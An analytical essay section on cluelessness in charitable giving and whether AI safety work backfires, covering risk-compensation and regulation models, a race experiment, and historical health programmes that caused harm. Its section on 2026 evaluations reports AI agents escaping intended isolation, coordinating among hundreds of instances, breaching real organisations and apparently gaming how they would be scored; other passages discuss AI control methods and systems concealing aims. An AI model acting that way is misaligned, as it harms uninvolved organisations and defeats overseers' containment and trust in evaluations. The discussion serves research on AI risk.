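Suppose the outcomes a donor can describe are worth 10 units on average, but there is a 30% chance that the actual outcome will be one the donor hasn't thought of. If those unknown outcomes could be worth between −40 and 40 units on average, the expected value is somewhere between −5 and 19. The donor has little basis for narrowing that range, because nobody can list the possibilities they have missed.

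One could instead treat unimagined effects as a case of simple cluelessness and assume they average zero, which gives an expected value of 7. DiGiovanni distrusts intuitive estimates of this kind, partly because people keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. One example is the switch from beef to smaller animals, and a more extreme one is gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for a way to live forever. They could hardly have accounted for modern warfare when estimating whether their work was worthwhile.

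Critics reply that many of the supposed surprises in effective altruism were risks that people had discussed for years but misjudged. If so, they are evidence of ordinary error, which better judgement might correct, rather than of many effects that nobody has imagined.

### Going with a best guess

A donor can choose a number for p. Greaves allows that this may be the right response, while Mogensen calls it naive. If p is 0.5, the bednet donation is worth 10 units and the donor should make it. Forecasters give precise probabilities for elections and wars on thin evidence, and they usually do better than chance. Someone who refused to bet because the evidence was mixed would ignore what they did know.

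The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* objects that conflicting evidence may give no reason to choose one way of weighing it over another. A donor who settles on 0.54 will give the money and one who settles on 0.56 won't, though neither can justify their number over the other's. The record of forecasters is also limited support, because they learn within months whether they were right about an election, while nobody has checked a forecast of what a donation does over a thousand years.

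However, imprecise probabilities are arbitrary in a similar way. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, yet under the maximality rule a single extreme one can stop one option from counting as better than another. Donating is clearly better than doing nothing if the donor's range for p runs from 0.3 to 0.54, but not if it runs from 0.3 to 0.56. The charge that best guesses are arbitrary is fair, but it supports imprecise probabilities less than their defenders suggest.

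### Treating cluelessness as fragile belief

Some defenders of precise probabilities accept that there is a deeper problem, but think the problem is how easily the probability could change. A 50% belief that population growth is harmful is fragile because a few months of research might move it to 30% or 70%, whereas more thought won't change a 50% belief that a fair coin will land heads. On this view, complex cluelessness is mainly a reason to do more research.

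In the bednet example with p at 0.5, donating straight away is worth 10 units on average. If research could first establish whether population growth was harmful, the donor would give only when it wasn't, which is worth 55 units on average. The research is therefore worth up to 45 units, more than four times as much as donating straight away.

*Should you go with your best guess?* objects that a fragile belief is still a definite belief, whereas someone who is clueless has suspended judgement. This is true, but the practical difficulty seems more serious. Research can show whether mothers in Niger give birth less often when more of their children survive, but it can't show how those births will affect politics in the year 3000. For questions like that, the donor has to rely on a best guess.

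### Setting aside what one is clueless about

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) offers two versions of "bracketing", the common-sense idea that people should ignore the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains how they differ. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everybody else. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups whose combined gains and losses make it clear which option is better for the group as a whole.

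Under the bottom-up version, a donor considering bednets sets aside effects on distant generations and counts those on children who would otherwise die of malaria, and so has a reason to give.

But the bottom-up version can also ignore a guaranteed benefit. Suppose a drug will extend the life of one of two patients by ten years and shorten the other's by one year. Nobody knows which patient will benefit, and for each of them any probability of benefit between 5% and 95% is defensible. The expected effect on each patient could then be good or bad, so the bottom-up version sets both patients aside. The drug therefore appears to be worth nothing, although it is certain to add nine years in total. The top-down version avoids this mistake by considering the patients together, but several groups may qualify and favour different options.

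Bracketing is also hard to reconcile with impartial concern, since the effects it leaves out may be much larger than the ones it keeps. It can even discourage people from trying to understand the omitted effects. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, noted that the value of gathering more information can be left out too.

### The parity argument

Some people who work on wild animal welfare have developed their complaint of unequal treatment, as with bird-safe glass, into a parity argument. They say that if animals matter and we should judge actions mainly by their consequences, health charities and AI safety projects have side effects that are as hard to predict as those of wild animal welfare work. They support this by going through four ways of handling indirect effects.

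One approach is "spotlighting", which means counting the effects on a chosen group and ignoring everyone else. Health charities count the people they treat, and people who work on AI policy rarely ask what a law will do to wild animals, though it could affect them by changing mining and land use. If that is acceptable, a project to help birds may count only birds. Another approach is to set aside the effects one is clueless about, as in bracketing, which would also remove most worries about ecosystems.

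A donor could also assign precise probabilities to as many effects as possible, but in every field the resulting estimates would be so uncertain that small pieces of news could reverse them. The remaining approach is to support only projects that leave ecosystems unchanged. A few reforms to how people kill animals might meet that condition, but bednets and AI safety almost certainly don't.

The argument is convincing as an objection to double standards, but applying the same rule to every cause may produce different results. Under spotlighting, researchers can count deaths among the children whom bednets are meant to protect. But Ball's doubt about slowing American AI development concerns people whom spotlighting still counts, so considering only the effects on humans doesn't remove it.

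Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues more broadly against parity, saying that the worries about bednets either can be studied or are harmless. Writers predicted in 1948 and 1968 that growing populations would bring catastrophe, but since then life expectancy has risen and extreme poverty has fallen. GiveWell has looked for local side effects, including insecticide resistance and the loss of skilled workers from more urgent jobs, and thinks none of them is likely to outweigh the benefit. The chance that a saved child becomes a brutal military leader is a case of simple cluelessness.

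Friederich thinks attempts to shape the far future are different because they set off several large effects that interact and have no past record to study. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. An AI company that tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals could bring about advanced AI before anyone agrees on how to control it. Friederich is partly answering a 2020 lecture in which Greaves responded to cluelessness by recommending work aimed at the long term, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. He thinks such work can make cluelessness worse.

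His defence of bednets is strong for the next few decades but weaker beyond that, because a good record since 1948 is little evidence about the next thousand years, and his discussion of bednets leaves out farmed animals.

### What bracketing leaves of AI safety

Even under bracketing, only some donors can conclude that bednets are clearly beneficial. Someone who is sure that farmed chickens have bad lives can tell that more chicken farming is harmful, and is clueless only about how much that harm matters. If the extra chickens count as a group, bracketing keeps that harm in the calculation. The offsets of 0.21 and 2.31 for Nigeria might both be defensible, which would make the sign unclear again. But for donors who count only people, bracketing leaves the reduction in child deaths that trials have measured.

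AI safety work arguably has nothing comparable. Its main intended benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, and nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. That benefit is itself in doubt, because a technique that makes AI systems easier to control could prevent a disaster or encourage a company to release a more powerful system sooner. Someone who can't say which effect is larger is clueless about the effect on everybody a catastrophe would kill, so bracketing sets all of those people aside. Some practical benefits might remain, such as fewer security flaws in current products, but most donors support the work for other reasons. Defenders of bracketing generally expect it to favour global health and animal welfare.

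The opposing argument is that an AI catastrophe could kill people alive now, so the benefit of AI safety work needn't depend on the distant future. Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 odds for the next 20 to 50 years. Suppose a project would lower the risk by some amount if it worked and raise it by the same amount if it backfired. If every defensible probability of success is above one half, the project's expected benefit to people alive today is positive, and it still counts under bracketing.

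The benefit could then be large even if the project hardly changes the risk. At $4,500 a life, $1 million spent on bednets saves about 220 people. A safety project with the same budget would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by about one in 36 million. If it had a 52% chance of lowering the risk and a 48% chance of raising it by the same amount, that amount would have to be about one in 1.4 million. If the chance of lowering the risk were only 48%, the project would do harm in expectation whatever the size of the change. If both figures are defensible, bracketing removes the benefit, so the case for AI safety depends on whether evidence about backfire can rule out the 48% figure.

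## What evidence exists on whether AI safety work backfires

If the chance that an AI safety project lowers the risk of catastrophe could be either 48% or 52%, nobody can say whether to fund it. Evidence about how safety work goes wrong might narrow that range. Critics have proposed several ways safety work could cause harm, and most of the evidence for them comes from historical examples and formal models. There are also a few experiments and, since July 2026, public reports of AI agents breaking into real organisations during evaluations.

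### Faster progress and new AI companies

One of the oldest complaints is that safety work speeds up AI progress as a by-product, an effect known as capabilities externalities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, which made models better at following instructions and therefore much easier to sell. Critics now raise the same worry about interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and about tests of what models can do.

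RLHF fairly clearly improved AI products, but it is much harder to say how many months of progress it added, since other researchers might have developed it soon afterwards for commercial reasons.

Some defenders also deny that faster progress is always bad. In a growth model by the economist Philip Trammell, acceleration shortens the time society spends at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Acceleration in this model typically raises the risk of catastrophe only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds to the danger.

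How reassuring that is depends on where the danger comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes risk that builds up each month a dangerous system exists from risk that comes with each new advance. Suppose a dangerous period lasts 20 months, with a 1% chance of disaster each month. Shortening it to 16 months lowers the total risk from 18% to 15%. But if the danger comes from the advances themselves, going faster removes none of it and leaves less time for safety research. Many people who worry about AI believe safety research is already too slow, so they have reason to think acceleration is harmful.

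Concern about safety also contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders reply that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better for the leading developers to be people who worry about catastrophe. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without those companies.

Models of AI races suggest that the effect of founding a cautious company depends on how close the competitors are. If safety greatly reduces performance, evenly matched companies neglect it to get ahead, while a company with a clear lead can be careful. A new cautious company would therefore help if it pulled well ahead, but do harm if it only made the race closer. The three companies now compete closely with one another, which fits the harmful outcome better, although the race might have been just as close without them.

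### Safety advances that lead to riskier systems

A safety advance might encourage a developer to release a more dangerous system than it would otherwise have dared to. *Notes on risk compensation* shows how this could happen even with a single company. Let S be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done, and C the capability of the system that the company releases. In the model, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

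$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

The company values a catastrophe at zero and any other outcome at C + k, where k is the value of life without the new system. It maximizes P × (C + k) by choosing C = S − k, or by releasing nothing if S is below k.

Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Doubling the safety work would raise this to 78% if the company released the same system. But the company instead chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. The offset is about 1.8, so the safety work backfires.

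The company's choice makes sense by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. But everyone else shares the danger without having chosen it, as pedestrians do when a driver wearing a seatbelt speeds up.

The result requires k to be positive, meaning the company prefers life without the system to a catastrophe. If it is indifferent between them, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work people do. The company must also have chosen to release a less capable system than it could have. If costs or technical limits had kept capability at 1, the extra safety work would have raised the chance of survival to the full 78%. In this example, the extra work backfires only if the company could have released a system more than twice as capable as the one it chose.

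A commenter on the essay objected that AI companies weren't holding back much, so they had little restraint to relax. The essay accepts this about the systems of its time but expects companies to hold back more as systems become more dangerous. That has started to happen. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so it is no longer safe to assume that companies are going as fast as they can.

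Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying technology races, describes a model by Robert Trager and others in which several companies compete. A company that accepts more risk can build a better system and is more likely to beat its rivals. If a safety advance reaches all the companies, they can use it to build better systems at the same level of danger as before, and competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

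In that model, a safety advance increases total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. If companies are already close to the best performance they can achieve, safety advances always reduce risk. Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when companies care least about safety.

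The two models differ on how easily safety work backfires, but they have similar implications for how to avoid it. Research that makes only moderately capable systems safer gives companies little reason to release more powerful ones. Research that makes the most powerful systems safer is more likely to be offset, but many safety researchers think it will matter most in the end.

False reassurance makes the problem worse. In the single-company example, suppose S is 2 but the company believes it is 4. The company releases a system with a capability of 3, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. Work that only makes a system look safer would therefore do harm with no offsetting benefit.

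Defenders of technical safety work answer that much of it does the reverse. Evaluations can show a company that its system is more dangerous than the company thought, and shared evidence makes it less likely that one overconfident company will proceed alone. This argument is plausible, but it applies only where researchers report bad news as readily as good news.

Delays make these effects hard to measure. A company needs time to respond to a safety advance by building something more powerful, and risk is lower until it does. If releases don't change in the month after a safety paper is published, that is weak evidence about the paper's eventual effect.

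### Regulation, polarisation and power

Rules can also make companies do less for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medicine. The developer invests in safety first, then the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue.

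In a simple version with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that raises safety by x pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety, so the product has 2 units and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can spend nothing on safety, because the law will force the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, while the developer earns 3.2 instead of 3 and the specialist's profit drops to 0.64.

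A better-placed rule has the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 1.2 and the final product has to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2, which raises safety to 2.4, and each earns about 3.4. Neither would do this on its own, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue.

In a model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules on specialists backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that without regulation the developer would have invested something and the specialist would have made a profit. In a numerical example with three specialists, such a rule lowered safety in two of the three fields. But the model assumes that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it and punish violations. The result matters for how laws are written, but it gives little reason to expect that AI regulation in general will do harm.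 No government has yet produced data that would test the model.

Critics also fear that campaigning will polarise the public, so that some politicians oppose AI safety because of who supports it. This is more a prediction than a finding, but experiments like those on geoengineering messages could test part of it by measuring whether people of different parties disagree more after reading the same appeal.

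Defenders of advocacy point out that AI companies have to spend money to lobby against it, and that many people distrust these companies. They also want organisations with plans ready in case a serious accident makes governments willing to act, and think having such organisations before COVID-19 would have helped with pandemic preparedness. These are reasonable answers to the worry about lobbying, but they don't show that campaigns won't divide voters.

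The dispute over power is harder to settle with data. Safety rules that leave advanced AI to a few companies or governments could make authoritarian rule easier, while rules that spread it widely could make misuse more likely. Some critics also think a takeover by the wrong people could be worse than a takeover by AI. If so, preventing only an AI takeover might do harm. The best reply is that doing nothing also affects who ends up with power, and there is no reason to assume the result would be better. That is a reason to try to influence the outcome, but it doesn't settle whether control of AI should be concentrated or spread out.

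AI systems might also have experiences that matter morally. If they can suffer, some methods of controlling them may hurt them. Weighing that harm against human safety would be even more uncertain than weighing the welfare of chickens against that of people.

### Fewer warning signs

Safety work may also prevent the small failures that would have alarmed people into doing more. A September 2026 version of this argument has two parts.

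The first part is that charity funding can replace money AI companies would have spent on safety. Companies already pay for some safety research, because accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A company should keep spending on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for research the company would have done anyway, the company can spend the savings on more capable AI. The charity's money has then achieved almost nothing and may have slightly sped up the company's capabilities work.

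The second part compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies and governments more worried, so they do more about safety. As failures become less common, they worry less and do less. Outside work that reduces visible failures may therefore replace effort that the failures would have prompted, even if the company would never have done that work itself.

In that case the offset is close to 1, so the work is more useless than harmful. The offset could exceed 1 if governments would agree on a treaty only after a large and frightening failure, and safety work makes such a failure less likely. The argument therefore supports keeping some methods for controlling AI systems in reserve until the systems are powerful enough to take over if the methods aren't used, at which point leaving them unused could be disastrous.

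Its author acknowledges that companies and governments respond to failures late and unevenly, and may do too much or too little. Nobody knows exactly when AI systems will become able to take over, which the author also lists as a limit. The argument doesn't apply to research that has no effect on visible failures, such as work on verifying a treaty or ambitious work on aligning much more powerful systems. The author also accepts that committed people inside AI companies do useful work, partly by stopping their employers from hiding problems instead of fixing them.

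The argument also assumes that failures will be visible, that people will contain them, and that governments will respond well. An AI system that conceals its aims gives people no warning to respond to. The argument also faces a moral objection, like the one MacMartin made about geoengineering, that withholding protection to frighten people into acting means accepting that somebody will get hurt.

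The evidence is mainly how companies have reacted to recent incidents, so it is too early to tell whether their new interest in safety will last. Defenders can also answer that a good evaluation produces a warning without an accident. The evaluations that went wrong in 2026 were meant to do this.

### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played as rival technology companies in an online race. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time. The player who was ahead when it ended won 100 units of game money.

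A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

The analysis covered 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe.

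The game's design may explain why players did not respond to risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race outright but has a 10% chance of losing everything, which gives an average of about 99 units. So even the version with the highest risk gave players a strong reason to play Unsafe occasionally.

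The rival's behavior seemed to matter more. In one analysis, players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they warn that it doesn't isolate cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

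If players do copy each other, a careful new company might make its rivals more careful, and a reckless one might make them less careful. This somewhat supports both sides of the argument about founding AI companies.

A lower maximum risk makes Unsafe development less dangerous, so comparing the experiment's three versions gives a rough idea of the effect of a safety advance, though the experiment didn't test one. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time when the maximum was 90% or 60%, and 64% when it was 10%. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the tables agree with these figures.) Between the 60% and 10% versions, the extra Unsafe choices offset only about 3% of the reduction in average risk. There was no offset between the 90% and 60% versions, but the lower maximum would have backfired if players in the 60% version had chosen Unsafe more than about 85% of the time.

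This is mild evidence against strong risk compensation, but the researchers ran the three versions in different months, with different mixes of nationalities, so the groups may not have been comparable. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everybody. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in training powerful AI, helped fund the work. A stronger test would give a random half of the pairs a safety improvement partway through a race, and make both players lose their money in any disaster.

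### An alignment prompt with opposite effects

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by medical treatment, reports a case in which a safety measure appeared to make AI agents behave worse. Fukui, a psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten agents living in a closed institution under an authority figure whose demands became increasingly coercive. In each group, 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents received a prompt telling them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect the vulnerable. Fukui ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, 150 runs in total.

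Fukui scored the groups with an index that rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective statements. In English, giving every agent the prompt lowered the index from 1.27 to −1.22, a very large improvement. In Japanese, it raised the index from −0.52 to 1.00. The Japanese effect was less certain, and its interval ran from almost zero to more than twice the estimate.

Fukui attributes the difference to how the agents tried to protect each other. In Japanese, about 89% of protective statements were general appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person. If this explanation is right, the prompt produced false reassurance, because an agent that says everyone should support each other sounds safe but may do nothing for the victim.

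But the index may not measure harm well. A program counted keywords, and an agent's private thoughts counted as a sign of trouble even when the agent was thinking about how to refuse. When the authority figure tried to enforce silence near the end, 74% of Japanese agents refused if all of them had the prompt, against 52% if none did. By that measure the prompt helped, even if the refusals were collective and vague, as Fukui replies.

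The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the prompt was always in English or translated for each language. The abstract describes all four of its studies as preregistered, but the text calls this one exploratory. In a later study of 16 languages, the index improved in half and worsened or hardly changed in the rest. Another study found that the reversal in Japanese depended on which AI model Fukui used.

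The experiment also tested instructions in a prompt, which developers can change in minutes, rather than the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Its most useful lesson is that a safety measure tested only in English may fail in other languages. Developers can find such failures by testing in those languages, so this kind of backfire seems easier to correct than most.

### Evaluations that led to real break-ins

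The clearest documented harm from safety work comes from tests of whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Companies run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them.

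Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. These cases involved several models and two companies, so they can't all have come from a single careless test.

The victims suffered real harm and had never agreed to take part. The evaluations were partly responsible, because they gave agents hacking tasks without properly containing the agents. The results may therefore be weaker evidence of how the same models would behave in ordinary office work.

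But the evaluations also revealed that the isolation the developers had relied on didn't work, and that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack nobody had asked for. OpenAI responded with its two-week pause, and Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It is much better to discover such weaknesses in a limited incident than when a more powerful system exploits them.

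Suppose, very pessimistically, that the break-ins were as bad as 1,000 deaths. The evaluations would still do more good than harm if they lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by more than one in eight million. If they raised the chance by one in eight million instead, the break-ins would only double their total harm. The sign of their overall effect therefore depends far less on the harm that investigators can document than on whether the evaluations make a later catastrophe more or less likely, which nobody has measured.

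The warning-sign argument implies that the break-ins may have done more good than evaluations that went smoothly, because they frightened more people. That benefit would be luck and wouldn't justify carelessness in the next evaluation. This possibility makes the effects of safety work hard to classify, as does the chance that a success will make people complacent.

### No comparison group and no count of disasters averted

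A trial of AI safety work would need several separate AI industries, only some of which did safety research. Comparing individual companies doesn't work very well either, because they use the same published research, hire each other's staff and respond to each other's products. A safety technique that one company publishes soon reaches the others, much as resistant bacteria can spread from treated villages to placebo villages.

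Nobody can count the catastrophes averted either, because if none happens, the danger may never have been great. Without an estimate of the intended benefit, researchers cannot calculate how much of it an unwanted effect offsets, even when that effect is well documented.

Formal models fill this gap with assumptions. Gan considers a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If it moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting chance is lower. The starting figures are judgements about a scenario. The model also assumes that safety research makes AI less dangerous, so these results can't show that it does.

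Researchers could still test some of the individual routes by which safety work might backfire. They could study whether campaign messages divide voters, test safety prompts in more languages, and record whether companies release riskier systems after a safety advance. The last would be difficult because companies rarely reveal which systems they decided not to release.

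## How fast each field detects and corrects harm

A programme that might do harm is much less risky if someone will notice the harm and stop it. Someone has to measure the harm and show that the programme caused it, and the people in charge then have to change or end the programme. Each of these three steps can take decades or never happen.

### What early detection is worth

Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good every year and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm. On average it is worth 28 units a year, or 560 over 20 years. If somebody would discover the harm and stop the programme after three years, the bad case would cost 240 units instead of 1,600, and the expected value would be

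$$0.6 \times 2{,}000 - 0.4 \times 240 = 1{,}104$$

Each further year of delay lowers the programme's expected value by 32 units. Detection can also change the sign of that value. If the chance of harm were 60% rather than 40%, the programme would be worth −160 units without detection and 656 with it.

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Stopping a good programme after three years loses 1,700 units, so in the original example monitoring does more harm than good if it wrongly ends more than about 53% of good programmes. Some harm also continues after a programme stops. If that harm lasted another ten years, the 1,104 would drop to 784.

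Suppose instead that the bad outcome is a single, irreversible disaster that causes a loss of 1,600 units. The expected value is again 560, but finding the cause faster would not raise it, because there is no further harm to prevent. Only a warning before the disaster would help. Unless the disaster killed everyone, people might use what they learned to make other programmes safer.

### A measles vaccine that raised girls' mortality

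Measles vaccine works poorly in young babies because antibodies from their mothers interfere with it. In the 1980s researchers tried giving babies a "high-titre" vaccine, with at least ten times as much virus as the standard one, at four to six months instead of nine. The babies produced enough antibodies, and in 1989 WHO recommended the vaccine for places where measles was a major danger to young infants.

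*Child Mortality Following Standard, Medium or High Titre Measles Immunization* (Knudsen, Aaby and colleagues, 1996) combined the West African trials. Children who received the high-titre vaccine died at 1.33 times the rate of those assigned to the standard one (interval 1.02 to 1.73). The ratio was 1.86 for girls and 0.91 for boys. No single trial had found a significant difference in overall mortality.

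The harm also took time to appear. *Sex-specific differences in mortality after high-titre measles immunization in rural Senegal* (Aaby, Samb and colleagues, 1994) found that babies given the main high-titre vaccine died at 0.60 times the rate of the placebo group between five and ten months of age, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial that stopped at ten months would have made the vaccine look safe, but from the age of two, children who had received it died at about twice the rate of the comparison group.

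Researchers reported their results from Guinea-Bissau and The Gambia to WHO's immunisation programme in January 1990. In February 1991, an advisory committee recommended continuing with the vaccine but asked for longer follow-up in future studies. WHO withdrew its recommendation in June 1992, 29 months after the first reports. Routine use of the vaccine in the Senegalese study area had already ended in November 1990.

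The evidence is still not overwhelming. Fournais, Zimakoff and colleagues (2025), in *Measles vaccines and non-specific effects on mortality or morbidity*, estimated a 22% rise in the risk of death overall and a 45% rise for girls, but called the figure for girls inconclusive. If WHO had waited for certainty about girls, it might still be recommending the vaccine.

### Fluid boluses

When a child is in shock, too little blood reaches the organs, and doctors often respond by quickly running fluid into a vein. Kiguli, Akech and colleagues (2014) say in *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* that the recommendation to give these "boluses" rested largely on expert opinion and two series of cases from one hospital. Hospitals could count the deaths, but many children in shock die with or without a bolus, so nobody could tell whether boluses were causing some of the deaths.

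Kiguli and her co-authors had worked on FEAST, the first large trial to compare giving fluid boluses with giving none. It enrolled 3,141 children with fever and signs of shock at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Within 48 hours, 10.5% of the children given a bolus had died, compared with 7.3% of the others. About 68 more children died in the bolus groups than would have died at the lower rate. The trial's monitoring committee stopped it early, and the results appeared in May 2011 as *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection*.

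The charity Médecins Sans Frontières changed its guideline ten months later. WHO's guidelines of May 2013 still recommended boluses for children who met a narrow definition of shock, which required cold hands or feet, slow blood flow to the skin and a weak, fast pulse. Only 65 children in FEAST met that definition. Of the 50 who were given a bolus, 24 died, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't.

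WHO kept the recommendation in 2016, saying that 65 children were too few for reasonable certainty, according to Houston, George and Maitland (2018) in *Implications for paediatric shock management in resource-limited settings*. They reply that the small group's results are in the same direction as the whole trial's, and that hurried doctors will also give boluses to children outside the narrow definition. Sixty-five children can't settle the question alone, but WHO had no trial showing a benefit in that group either, so the uncertainty was a weak reason to keep the treatment.

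*Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria* (George and Maitland, 2025) says that boluses are still the standard emergency treatment for shock worldwide. Some of that use may be justified, because the FEAST hospitals had no intensive care and the trial's results may not apply to hospitals that have it.

### Bangladesh's tubewells

In the 1970s, UNICEF and the government of Bangladesh began promoting tubewells, which draw groundwater through a narrow pipe, so that families could stop drinking from ponds and rivers that spread diarrhoea. Nobody tested the water for arsenic, which occurs naturally in much of the country's shallow groundwater. Arsenic has no taste, and it usually takes years to damage the skin and decades to cause cancer.

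Doctors in West Bengal, across the border from Bangladesh, diagnosed arsenic poisoning in 1983, but Bangladeshi officials didn't confirm that the country's wells were contaminated until 1993. By then tens of millions of people were at risk. The harm was fairly easy to attribute, because a chemical test can show which wells contain arsenic.

Correction was harder because families had sunk millions of private wells, and going back to ponds would have brought back the diarrhoea. In the early 2000s a national campaign tested nearly five million wells and painted the unsafe ones red, yet millions of people still drink contaminated water. The wells also protected people from germs, so it isn't clear that they did more harm than good.

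### The Cambridge-Somerville youth programme

Between 1939 and 1945, counsellors in two Massachusetts cities befriended boys from working-class areas to keep them out of crime. They visited about twice a month, tutored the boys and took them on trips. The organisers had matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got a counsellor. After wartime cuts, 253 pairs remained.

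Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. A third, from 1975 to 1979, found harm. The men who had received counselling were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before 35 (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*).

Researchers could attribute the harm to the programme 30 years later only because of the coin toss and because they could still trace nearly all the men. The programme had ended long before, so the discovery could only serve as a warning to others.

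The programme may also have done less harm than it first appeared. Welsh and colleagues traced deaths up to 2017, 72 years after the programme ended. The counselled men died at 1.18 times the rate of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (interval 0.98 to 1.41). They conclude that the earlier effect on mortality didn't persist, although the interval includes a sizeable increase in the death rate. They didn't follow up crime or alcoholism, so those findings still rest on the 1970s study.

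### Monitoring built into Niger's azithromycin programme

Niger is expanding mass azithromycin treatment across the country despite concern about antibiotic resistance, and the programme includes monitoring. *Azithromycin mass drug administration to reduce child mortality in Niger (AVENIR II)* (Arzika, Amza et al., 2026) describes a plan to treat about 3.3 million children while keeping a comparison group.

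The first stage tests whether the programme still saves lives under ordinary conditions. Researchers select 200 areas, each served by one health centre, in four regions, and randomly assign half to start treatment straight away and half to wait two years. The second stage tests what happens when the programme ends. Researchers draw another sample from areas that have already had treatment and assign some to stop for two years while the rest continue. No area goes without the drug for more than two years.

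Before the second stage, an algorithm uses the latest death rates to update the chance that each area will receive treatment. The planners expect only 5% to 10% of areas to be waiting or stopped at any time, which limits the number of children who go untreated. A health ministry committee reviews progress every year and can change or end the programme.

The mortality measurement should be sensitive enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the earlier AVENIR trial. The researchers expect an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 6.6 deaths per 1,000 live births. AVENIR found about two fewer deaths per 1,000 child-years, or roughly 10 fewer per 1,000 births over five years of childhood.

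The test for resistance is weaker. With about 10% of a common pneumonia-causing bacterium already resistant in untreated areas, the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 17%, so they could easily miss a rise to 13%. They also planned no formal analysis between the measurements taken every two years.

The design can't reveal much about resistance over decades either. Areas that wait get the drug after two years, so by year four the researchers can compare four years of treatment with two, but not with none. According to the registry entry, as copied in Tundra Space's *Azithromycin for Child Survival in Niger II*, the trial started in April 2024 and is planned to end in April 2028. Resistance that kills people in the 2040s would show up only if someone kept monitoring. Still, few programmes of this size include a randomised test that could show whether they have stopped working.

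### Harms that nobody corrects or looks for

Warnings don't always lead to correction. The American biofuel mandate is still in force 18 years after Searchinger and colleagues warned about emissions from land clearing, and Congress has since told the Treasury to ignore those emissions when calculating a fuel tax credit.

Part of the reason is that the evidence comes from models, so supporters of the mandate can dispute the third step, attribution. Farmers and fuel producers also earn money from the policy, so they have a reason to defend it. WHO had an easier decision with the measles vaccine because countries could go back to the standard one.

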